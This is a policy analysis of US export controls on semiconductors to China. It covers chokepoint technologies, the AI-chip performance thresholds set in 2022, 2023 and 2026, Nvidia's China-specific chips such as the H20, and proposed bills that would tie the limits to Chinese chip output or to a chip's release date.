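News since the forecast has changed the outlook only slightly. The Information's July 2026 article, *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, overstated the scale of production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. If the new machines are as good as the one ASML introduced in 2009, which could make 28 nm chips, the second method now estimates that China will reach 7 nm between 2032 and 2035, because ASML took six to nine years to make the same advance. That is about a year earlier than the previous estimate.

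A Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source for EUV machines in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the light source was three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of the machine. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* recommends caution about all such announcements and points out that China made its 7 nm chips on ASML machines stockpiled before the restrictions.

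It is harder to predict when China will be able to make its own HBM. China already has a maker of ordinary memory chips, CXMT, to build on. But HBM improves with each generation, so a Chinese version of an older generation might not be good enough for the AI chips being made by then.

An electrostatic chuck is a plate that uses an electric charge to hold a wafer in place while a tool works on it. Four Japanese companies, NGK Insulators, Shinko, TOTO and Kyocera, are among the largest makers of ceramic chucks. TechInsights' *Critical Subsystems Ceramic Electrostatic Chucks on the Platform* put the market at about $1.1 billion in 2022. That is small compared with the $385 billion of chips China imported in 2024, so a control would cost exporters little.

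Estimates of how concentrated the chuck market is depend on what is counted, as two reports from the market-research seller GII show. *2026年全球半導體蝕刻設備靜電吸盤市場研究報告*, which covers chucks for etching tools, puts the top three firms' share of revenue at 58 percent. *全球靜電吸盤市場*, which covers all chucks and includes the toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research, puts the top five firms' share at 93 percent. An official could cite the first figure to call the market competitive or the second to call chucks a chokepoint.

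The only hint about how long replacement takes comes from a promotional summary, Foriio's *OEM Electrostatic Chucks*, which states that toolmakers take several years to approve a new supplier. A Chinese toolmaker that had lost its Japanese supplier would probably approve a new one faster.

### China's own list

Another way to find chokepoints is to look at what the target country complains about. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China could not make well enough itself. The list included lithography machines, chips, photoresists and operating systems, but also goods with little connection to chips, such as lidar (laser sensors for cars and robots) and the separators inside lithium batteries.

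Chinese companies have clearly overcome some of these. They now lead the market for car lidar and make most of the world's battery separators. Operating systems are a partial success. Huawei released its own for smartphones in 2021, but Dallas writes that engineers who examined it found Android under a new name, and Huawei then promised a version without Android code. Chinese companies have not yet solved lithography at commercial scale. Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the photoresist market even for the older DUV machines.

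The list is useful because it gives the buyer's view from before the broad controls of 2022. It is also clearly biased, since it comes from a newspaper of the science ministry, which has reason to argue for more research money. It covers technologies that China lacked, not all of which foreign governments could withhold. An official who had treated all 35 as lasting chokepoints would have been wrong about batteries and lidar within a few years.

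### The case against chokepoints

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums complains that "chokepoint" has no clear definition and that governments adopted the idea without testing it. His main objection is that controls create the incentive to replace what they restrict. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little interest in domestic suppliers because foreign products were better and cheaper. Once they couldn't rely on foreign products, they had to help Chinese suppliers improve. Baums quotes a Chinese technology blogger who called the blockade a "rare opportunity" for those suppliers.

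Chinese toolmakers have gained ground. McGuire gives their 2023 share as 14 percent of the home market and 3.2 percent of the world market, the latter more than double its 2020 level. By October 2025 a brokerage estimate in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) put the home share at 21 percent. But China has barely begun to replace foreign lithography machines, even though the incentive has been at least as strong as for any other tool. McGuire thought a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably do no better than 90 nm, a process from 2004. The incentive matters most where the engineering is manageable, which is a reason to measure replacement time separately for each tool.

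Dallas, a professor at Union College, objects that market share is a poor measure of leverage. He compares Huawei, which designs chips, with SMIC, which makes them. American firms had over 90 percent of the market for the design software that Huawei needed, and around 90 percent for several of the deposition tools that SMIC needed. Both companies came under US controls at about the same time. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, while SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the three years after the controls on it began.

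His explanation is that Huawei rented its software on short licences, which the sellers could end at once, whereas SMIC already owned its machines and kept using them. Huawei also lost its foreign manufacturers, and customers like Huawei then had to buy from SMIC. A worldwide chip shortage in those years also raised demand, so the controls probably explain only part of SMIC's growth. He expects the positions to reverse in the longer run, because Huawei can move into other businesses and SMIC can't make much progress without better machines. Anyone looking for chokepoints should also ask whether the supplier can withdraw the input after selling it.

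Dallas also warns of "mirage" chokepoints, which look strong on a map of today's suppliers because the map doesn't show how the target could get around them. Huawei might redesign a telecoms base station to use 28 nm chips instead of 14 nm ones. A company that can't buy the best AI chips can connect more of the weaker ones, or train its models in a data centre abroad. Chinese firms are also investing in RISC-V, a free and open standard for the basic instructions a chip follows, which would make licensed American designs less important.

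### When slow replacement is enough

Supporters of controls can accept much of this and still reply that a chokepoint doesn't have to last for ever. If the aim is to gain time, it only has to last long enough. The criticism of mirages does change how to count the time, though. Let R be the years until the target can replace the input, A the years until it finds an acceptable way around it, and S the years that its existing stock will last. Then, as long as the stock runs out first:

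Years of denial = the smaller of R and A, minus S

Suppose a part takes eight years to replace, a redesign that avoids it takes three, and the target has a one-year stockpile. The control leaves the target without the part or a way around it for two years, from when the stockpile runs out to when the redesign is finished. The eight-year figure, which officials are most likely to quote, makes no difference because the redesign is finished first. Two years would be enough for a government that wants an 18-month delay, but not for one that wants lasting dependence.

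EUV machines score well on this measure. No EUV machine has entered China, so S is zero, and R is at least a decade on the forecast above. 7 nm chips have been made without EUV, but Dallas himself expects that method to work no further than 5 nm and to need subsidies until then. Immersion DUV machines score less well because China imported about 180 DUV machines of various kinds between 2021 and 2024. Blocking new ones would limit how fast Chinese output can grow, but the fabs could keep making chips with the machines they have.

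## Setting a performance threshold from today's chips

Officials who want to control AI chips need a rule that separates the chips they want to restrict from the processors in phones, games consoles and ordinary servers. The United States uses numerical limits. It set them for AI processors in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2026, each time basing them on chips already on sale. After each of the first two rules, Nvidia released chips for China that the limits did not cover.

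### The choices in a threshold

Officials have to choose which properties to measure, what level triggers the control, whether to measure a chip or a whole computer, and which products to exempt.

At least four properties affect how much AI work a chip can do: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it reads its memory, how much memory it has, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. If a threshold leaves one of these out, designers can improve that property as much as they like, so regulators who omit it are assuming that it won't matter much by itself.

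The property must also be one that someone can check. The 2022 rule measured performance in "operations" per second, and commenters complained that the industry did not define the word consistently. One asked whether the chip in a network router might qualify, since the text counted even shuffling bits as an operation. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not meant to cover telecoms equipment, and it replaced the old measure with total processing performance (TPP), which counts only multiply-and-add steps.

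A chip factory needs a different test, because it sees a customer's layout but may not know how fast the finished chip will run. Under the 2023 rule, factories had to treat a Chinese customer's design as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has 54.2 billion) and used high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Measuring whole computers would come closer to what the government cares about, since AI developers use chips by the thousand. US rules define a supercomputer this way, as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. But one commenter pointed out that a buyer can start below that limit and quietly upgrade later. A limit on each chip is much easier to apply because the seller knows the chip's specifications on the day of the sale.

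### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security took both of its 2022 limits from the A100. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 scores 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s.

The second condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Requiring both conditions also kept the control narrow. The rule excluded data-centre switch chips, which move thousands of gigabytes per second but do almost no AI arithmetic, and fast gaming cards, which do plenty of arithmetic but have slow links.

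However, a chip that has to meet two conditions can escape by failing one. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these as basically identical to the originals, apart from the slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s. (Nvidia couldn't simply turn the speed down in software and let buyers turn it up again, because the rule covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600.)

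Reducing the speed of the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. Suppose one step of training takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of exchanging data at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s the exchange takes 30 milliseconds, so cutting the link speed by a third lengthens the step by 10%, from 100 milliseconds to 110. Engineers can avoid most of that loss by having the chip calculate while it exchanges data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did something like this with a few thousand H800s.

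The 2022 rule deliberately left out memory bandwidth. Its limit on data transfer applied only to traffic with chips "other than volatile memories", and HBM is a volatile memory.

The original entry did, however, cover some hardware that hardly anyone was selling, including chips that calculate with light or with analogue signals. An analogue signal has no bit length, so BIS multiplied the speed of those chips by 8. Although the control as a whole had a short horizon, this small part of it anticipated future technology, and it placed almost no burden on exporters because so few products were affected. When BIS simplified the entry in 2023, it limited it to chips with "digital processing units". That appears to leave out purely analogue chips, which is a risk if they become important.

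### October 2023: density replaces links

A year later BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It dropped link speed from the test, as its separate summary confirms. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping link speed, but the new entry doesn't include it. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their arithmetic performance alone.

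To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, BIS added a limit on performance density. The new entry had two tiers:

| Tier | A data-centre chip falls in it if | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

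Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but it would stay in the upper tier because its density would still be 6.04. A quarter of an A100 would fall outside the rule, because its TPP would be 1,248 and neither tier covers anything below 1,600.

BIS needed a minimum like this because small modern chips can have a very high performance density. A phone processor that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 100 square millimetres has a TPP of only 320 but a performance density of 3.2. Without the minimum, this processor would fall in the lower tier.

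Dropping the link test also meant that the controls could cover gaming cards. BIS exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. Its slow links had kept it outside the 2022 rule, but now Nvidia had to notify BIS before selling it to China. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. The exemption is unusual because it depends partly on how a company markets a chip, even though buyers can ignore the marketing and install the chip in a data centre.

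BIS expected the new rule to produce about 3,000 notifications a year, but only 200 extra licence applications. It estimated that each notification would take around 20 minutes to fill in. This estimate leaves out the 25-day wait, which probably matters more to a seller.

### How the H20 stayed outside

The H20 uses the same size of chip as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with most of the arithmetic removed. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

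TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = about 2.9

This puts the H20 outside all four tests in the table, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. The chip misses the upper tier by a wide margin. In the lower tier, the first test starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points (1.3 percent) short. Its TPP is within the range of the second test, but that test also requires a density of 3.2, about 10 percent more than the H20 has.

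The limits also explain the H20's odd design. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of area to keep its density below 3.2 (2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750). That is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure. To comply, Nvidia therefore had to use an expensive piece of silicon and leave most of its potential computing speed unused, with only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed remaining.

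But the rule did not limit memory. The H20, which Nvidia could sell to China, was better than the banned H100 at the task that depends most on memory, because its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with roughly 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

### Why memory bandwidth became more valuable

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory, and it does only about two operations with each parameter.

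A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, or the whole model about 57 times, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could process about 2,100 tokens per second, so they are idle more than 97 percent of the time. The H100 has enough arithmetic capacity for about 14,000 tokens per second, but it can read the model only 48 times per second, so a single user would get faster answers from the H20.

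The H100 does better with many users, because one pass through memory can serve all of them. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and almost 300 on the H100. Operators group users together because, as CSIS pointed out, no company wants its processors idle. However, the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, which it has to read again for every new token and can't share between users. With long conversations, memory can therefore remain the limit even with many users.

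Reasoning models made memory bandwidth more important. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, 11 months after the second US rule. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A chip can process the words of a question at once, which mostly takes arithmetic, but it has to produce the steps one token at a time, with a pass through memory for each token. If a direct answer takes 500 tokens and a reasoned one takes 10,000, the chip makes 20 times as many passes, and its record of the conversation keeps growing. Developers also train these models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, so memory bandwidth now matters for part of the training.

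BIS wrote its 2023 limits to "ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled." Leaving out memory was reasonable given how developers trained models at the time, but it proved to be a mistake within about a year because people began to use AI chips differently.

### The H20 reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published rule covered neither property. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, so the limits in the control list stayed the same.

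In July the administration let the sales resume. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, says that China then told its companies not to buy the H20. China cited security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better American chips. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

So the government treated the same chip in three ways in under two years. It made the last change to keep Chinese developers on American chips, a reason unrelated to how chip performance is measured. A more complete threshold in 2023 would have kept the H20 out of China for longer, but the government would still have had to decide whether to allow its sale.

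### January 2026: two ceilings and a quota

The January 2026 rule instead uses limits to mark which controlled chips may get more lenient treatment. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the reason in a bureau press release: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

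The table shows where four chips fall, using rounded figures for TPP and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Far below on TPP |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Below both, on TPP by less than 1 percent |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both, so presumption of denial |

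Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best American chip with the best one that China could buy. They put the gap at 23.6 times when China's best option was the H20 and 3.54 times when it was the H200. This implies that the H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP, which matches the figures above.

BIS again seems to have based the threshold on a product, this time the MI325X. Nvidia has more room, since a chip could be a third faster than the H200 and still qualify. Nvidia could also in principle cut down a B200 by removing about 42 percent of its arithmetic speed and 19 percent of its memory bandwidth, much less than it removed from the H100 to make the H20.

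Two conditions in the rule make it difficult to sell a chip designed only for China. According to BIS's summary, the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule also limits exports of each chip to China to half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero. The rule therefore blocks the approach Nvidia took with the A800, H800 and H20, and regulators don't have to guess which property Nvidia would cut next.

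The quota is generous for older chips because it counts American sales from the day a chip first shipped. The H200 therefore began with a large allowance even as American buyers were moving to newer models. Khawam estimates that allowance at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

BIS also describes the quota in two ways, as a number of chips in its explanation and as their combined TPP in the binding text. Both give the same limit for a single model. But if an application covered several models, a company might use American sales of a weak chip to justify exporting more of a strong one.

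A quota matters because limits on each chip don't restrict how many are sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Compared chip by chip, selling it gives China little that it doesn't already have. But they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. China most lacks large numbers of good chips, which H200 sales could supply.

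The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. In 2022, BIS relied on the highest value in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. But a laboratory can't tell where the chips go next. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, warned that buyers could redirect the chips once they were inside China.

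### Measuring several properties at once

Regulators could respond to chips like the A800 and the H20 by measuring more properties. This widens the control if meeting any one threshold is enough for a chip to be covered, because a designer then has to keep every property below its threshold. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met all of its thresholds. Adding properties to a rule like that narrows it, because designers can avoid the control by weakening any one of them.

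The trouble with "or" is that ordinary products are often very good at one thing. A control on link speed alone would catch network switches. If BIS had copied the A100's memory bandwidth of 1,555 GB/s into a separate limit, it would now catch Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which reaches about 1,800. The 2023 rule dealt with the same problem for density by adding a minimum TPP, and that would work for memory too. For example, a limit covering any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a memory bandwidth of at least 3,000 GB/s would have caught the H20 from the start and left gaming cards alone. (The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its January 2026 version, also had separate limits on memory bandwidth, which Khawam thought might catch the H20.)

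Officials could find such gaps before publishing a rule by working out the best chip it would still allow. In 2022 that was an A100 or H100 with slower links. In 2023 it was a very large chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and as much fast memory as would fit. Officials would not need to forecast future technology to do this, because Nvidia built both kinds of chip from parts it already had. They would need to ask what each permitted chip would be good for, and in 2023 they were thinking mainly about training.

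The same exercise reveals gaps in the January 2026 limits. Applicants must report a chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, but the rule caps none of these. The limit on memory bandwidth excludes memory that a chip reaches over its links, as long as the applicant counts that traffic as link bandwidth. The limit also covers only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, so it misses the bandwidth of SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor, where some chips for running AI models keep their data. These gaps are less serious than the earlier ones because BIS can refuse such a chip under case-by-case review, whereas a chip outside the earlier limits needed no permission.

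Price is harder to account for in a threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but only 5.16 times as much per dollar. A buyer with enough money, electricity and space can make up part of the difference by buying more of the weaker chips, however many properties the government measures on each chip.

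## Keeping thresholds current as chips improve

A fixed limit soon becomes outdated. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured arithmetic speed doubling every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit equal to the speed of the best chip on sale today will be a seventh of the speed of the best chip four years from now.

Officials can keep a threshold current in four ways. They can revise it from time to time, as the United States has done since 2022. They can tie it to the best American chip, or to the best chip that the target country makes. Or they can pick a date and refuse licences for powerful chips that went on sale after it.

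The table projects a simple version of each design four years ahead. It measures performance in TPP and treats Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, as the best American chip. It assumes that China's best chip doubles in performance every two years, which is a guess.

| Design | Limit today (TPP) | Limit in four years | Share of the best American chip by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic revision, starting from the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 21,000 unless officials act | 5 percent |
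| A quarter of the best American chip | 14,000 | 97,000 | 25 percent |
| 110 percent of China's best chip | 13,700 | 55,000 | 14 percent |
| Nothing newer than the H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | 4 percent |

The limits start fairly close together, but after four years the highest is six times the lowest. A government that wants the largest lead would choose the last design, while one that wants to keep Chinese buyers on American chips would choose the third.

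### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States tried periodic revision during the Cold War, when it and its allies agreed on lists of banned technologies through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today, found that the controls kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect. A 1976 American report argued for controlling even commercial computers, because using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

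CoCom closed in 1994, but the US kept its own limits on computers. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, this was a theoretical peak that gave more credit for longer numbers. In 1991 the US defined a supercomputer as a machine of at least 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised that to 1,500. It then sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, and exporters needed a licence to send them computers above these levels:

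| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. The government left it unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in 30 months.

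The 1995 levels relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. The study argued that a useful threshold has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of machines that nobody can keep track of, because they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold by many dealers. The upper bound is the performance that important military work requires. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no threshold is useful. The study estimated the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and predicted that it would rise quickly.

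The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this reasoning in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It found that the study had little evidence that such machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with them. Both gaps would matter for any threshold based on what the target can already get.

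Ordinary processors soon overtook the limits, which Congress had made harder to update. In 1997, it required exporters to notify the government of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, and made the president wait 180 days before raising that threshold. President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 in July 1999, but it couldn't take effect until January 2000. In between, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

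Clusters were a more serious problem because raising the threshold did not address them. In 1994 NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary PC processors into a single parallel computer, and many others copied the idea. A buyer could connect many machines that were each below the threshold. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO concluded that the controls did not work because they applied to individual computers, and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The government still raised the MTOPS threshold twice more in the following 13 months.

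It replaced the measure in 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The new formula multiplies the speed of ordinary processors by 0.3 and that of vector processors, a specialised kind found in some supercomputers, by 0.9. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a machine could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second with ordinary processors before it needed a licence, but only 0.83 trillion with vector processors. The lower weight for ordinary processors meant that clusters of commodity parts reached the limit less quickly. Because the measure ignores arithmetic on numbers under 64 bits, it is nearly useless for AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

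The comparison with AI chips has limits. Personal computers sold in the tens of millions through shops, whereas a data-centre AI processor costs tens of thousands of dollars and goes mostly to large buyers, so the level of computing power that export controls can't restrict should rise more slowly. But the comparison still holds for clusters, because Chinese companies can also connect more of the weaker chips.

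### Tying the limit to the best American chip

A limit can rise automatically if the rule defines it as a fraction of the best American chip. The fraction then fixes how many years behind the buyer is:

Lag in years = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ fraction)

If the frontier doubles every 1.43 years, a limit set at half the frontier gives a lag of 1.43 years, and a limit set at a quarter gives a lag of 2.86 years. This is a numerical version of the "sliding scale" that Sullivan dropped in 2022.

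The frontier is easy to measure because manufacturers publish their chips' specifications and American laboratories can test the chips. The Chinese government can't influence the result, but American companies can. Cerebras, a California company, sells a processor the size of a whole wafer, and counting it as one chip would greatly raise the measured frontier. The rule would therefore have to count only chips that sell in large numbers.

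A bigger weakness is that the limit rises whether or not China has made any progress. In the table, buyers in China could import chips with a TPP of 97,000 after four years, when the best Chinese chip would reach only 50,000. A government that wanted to keep Chinese customers would be allowing almost twice the performance it needed to. If China caught up sooner than expected, the rule would block American chips that were no better than those Chinese buyers could already get at home.

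### Tying the limit to what China makes

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a threshold of this kind in April 2026 in a discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026). The draft would turn the idea in the committee's 2025 letter into a procedure.

The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence would first publish measures of AI hardware, covering at least processing power, link bandwidth and memory. They would use these to assess how good Chinese chips are and how many China makes. Within a year of the law's passage, and every year after, the secretary would set a limit for each chip at no more than 110 percent of the performance of the best Chinese chip. The government would deny licences for anything above the limit.

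A Chinese chip would count only if its makers produced enough to meet at least 25 percent of total annual demand from companies in China and the other countries of concern. This would keep a prototype from raising the limit. The chip would also have to be made in China, so a Chinese design made by TSMC in Taiwan would not count.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a reasonable choice for the best Chinese chip now in volume production. SemiAnalysis put its speed in 2025 at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth at 3,200 GB/s. If it passed the production test, the limits would be:

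TPP = 780 × 16 × 1.1 = about 13,700

Memory bandwidth = 3,200 × 1.1 = 3,520 GB/s

The H200 would fail both tests, with a TPP of 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800. The H100 would pass on bandwidth, at 3,350, but fail on TPP. Nvidia could bring the H100 under the limit by cutting its arithmetic speed by 13 percent, but the draft includes a quota like the one in the January 2026 rule, which would rule out a version made only for China. The A100, from 2020, would pass both tests.

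The draft doesn't explain how to choose the "most capable" chip when one is better at arithmetic and another at memory. Huawei's plans for late 2026 include the Ascend 950DT, with a TPP of about 8,000 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. Officials could take the best figure for each property, which would set the limits at a TPP of 13,700 and a bandwidth of 4,400 GB/s. If they used only the 950DT, the TPP limit would fall to 8,800 and the bandwidth limit would stay the same. Either way, the H20's bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s would be within the limit.

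For now, the production test would probably make these calculations irrelevant. Khawam gives figures that imply Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, and reports that Chinese firms want millions of chips. If demand were 2 million H200-equivalents, a single Chinese chip model would have to supply 500,000 to pass, which is more than China's entire output. Under the draft, the government must deny every application if no Chinese chip passes, so the bill would start as a complete ban even though it appears to permit chips slightly better than China's own.

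At most four models could pass the test at once, because each must meet at least a quarter of demand. A switch from one generation to the next could leave the old and new models both below that share for a year.

There is also a limit on the total. The secretary would presume denial if a sale would take AI hardware in the countries of concern above 5 percent of the American total, half the share in the committee's 2025 letter. The count includes Chinese-made chips, imports and hardware abroad that Chinese companies can reach over the internet. Read literally, it could include any foreign cloud service willing to rent to them. China may well be over 5 percent already. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their sample of large AI systems and China 15 percent. This puts China at a fifth of the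 American level, four times the cap. (Their sample covered only a minority of the world's systems.)

The cap also works against one of the draft's stated purposes, crowding Chinese chipmakers out of their home market, because that would require selling a lot of American hardware there.

### Who would measure Chinese chips

Performance is the easiest part to assess because officials can buy a Chinese chip and test it. Production is harder because it depends on how many usable chips each factory gets from a wafer, which Chinese companies keep secret. Demand is the hardest because nobody can observe what companies would have bought. Demand also depends on the export limit, since Chinese firms will order more chips if better ones are available.

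China could influence the results in either direction. If Beijing wanted better American chips, it could subsidise one model heavily enough to reach 25 percent of demand for a single year. The subsidy could then end without lowering the limit, because under the draft the limit can't fall the next year unless the secretary finds that a specific national security threat requires it. If Beijing wanted to protect Huawei, it could have its factories spread their output over several models so that none qualified. China's decision to discourage purchases of the H20 suggests that the second possibility is at least as likely.

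The rule against lowering the limit is meant to let exporters plan on selling a chip for more than a year, but it also makes overestimates permanent. If officials accept an inflated figure for a Chinese chip in 2027, the mistake will still affect the limit in 2030. It is also unclear what would happen if a chip passed the production test one year and failed it the next, because one clause would then require officials to deny all licences while another forbids lowering the limit. However, the draft does not oblige the secretary to approve any sale, so a future administration could refuse licences for chips below the limit.

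Annual assessment may also be too slow if the aim is to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips. If Chinese chips double in performance every two years, the best one improves by about 41 percent in a year. An American chip with 110 percent of the performance of last year's best Chinese chip would have only 78 percent of the performance of this year's, and Chinese buyers would have little reason to choose it.

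### Cutting off chips by date of first sale

The AI OVERWATCH Act combines fixed limits with a date, which is much easier to check than a country's chip production. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. In June, Representative Brian Mast proposed adding a similar text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

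The April and June texts have the same two tiers. The government could license the sale of "covered" chips to China only after certifying to Congress that the sale was safe and waiting at least 30 days. It would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips.

| Tier | A data-centre chip falls in it if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of at least 4,800; TPP of at least 2,400 with density of at least 1.6; TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 3.2; memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s; link bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s; the two bandwidths together at least 1,700 GB/s |
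| Restricted, whatever its age | TPP of at least 21,000; TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 21 |
| Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | TPP of at least 4,800; TPP of at least 2,400 with density of at least 1.6; TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 3.2 |

The H20 and H200 fall in the covered tier because of their memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits did not include. The H200's density of 19.4 is just below the limit of 21. The density limit covers a chip made from half of a B200, which would have a density of around 22 even though its TPP of about 18,000 would be below the limit of 21,000.

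The date rule leaves older chips like the H200 eligible while preventing Nvidia from designing a new one just below 21,000 TPP. Khawam explains that the rule is meant to stop a repeat of the H20. But the restricted tier has no test for bandwidth, so the rule would not automatically block a new chip of that kind. A chip with the H20's TPP and density would escape the ban even if it had twice the H20's memory bandwidth, although it would still be a covered chip and officials would have to certify each sale.

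The date also means that a chip released in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would be illegal to sell to China, while the H200, which is three times as fast, could still get a licence. That gives manufacturers a reason to keep making old designs.

Manufacturers have some influence over a chip's launch date, although China can't change it. The two texts don't define when a modified chip becomes a new one, so a company might put faster memory on an H200 and keep the name. If the cut-off date were in the future, companies could also rush to announce products before it. The bill avoids such early announcements because its date had already passed when the committee approved the January version.

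### Similar products and ordinary processors

Both texts also cover any product "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a chip on the existing control list. This clause could cover a design that does the same work without meeting the numerical thresholds, including an unfamiliar type of chip. It adds such products only to the covered tier, so they would require a licence rather than be banned. Exporters would find the clause hard to apply because they can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications but can't determine in the same way whether an official will consider it substantially similar to an H100.

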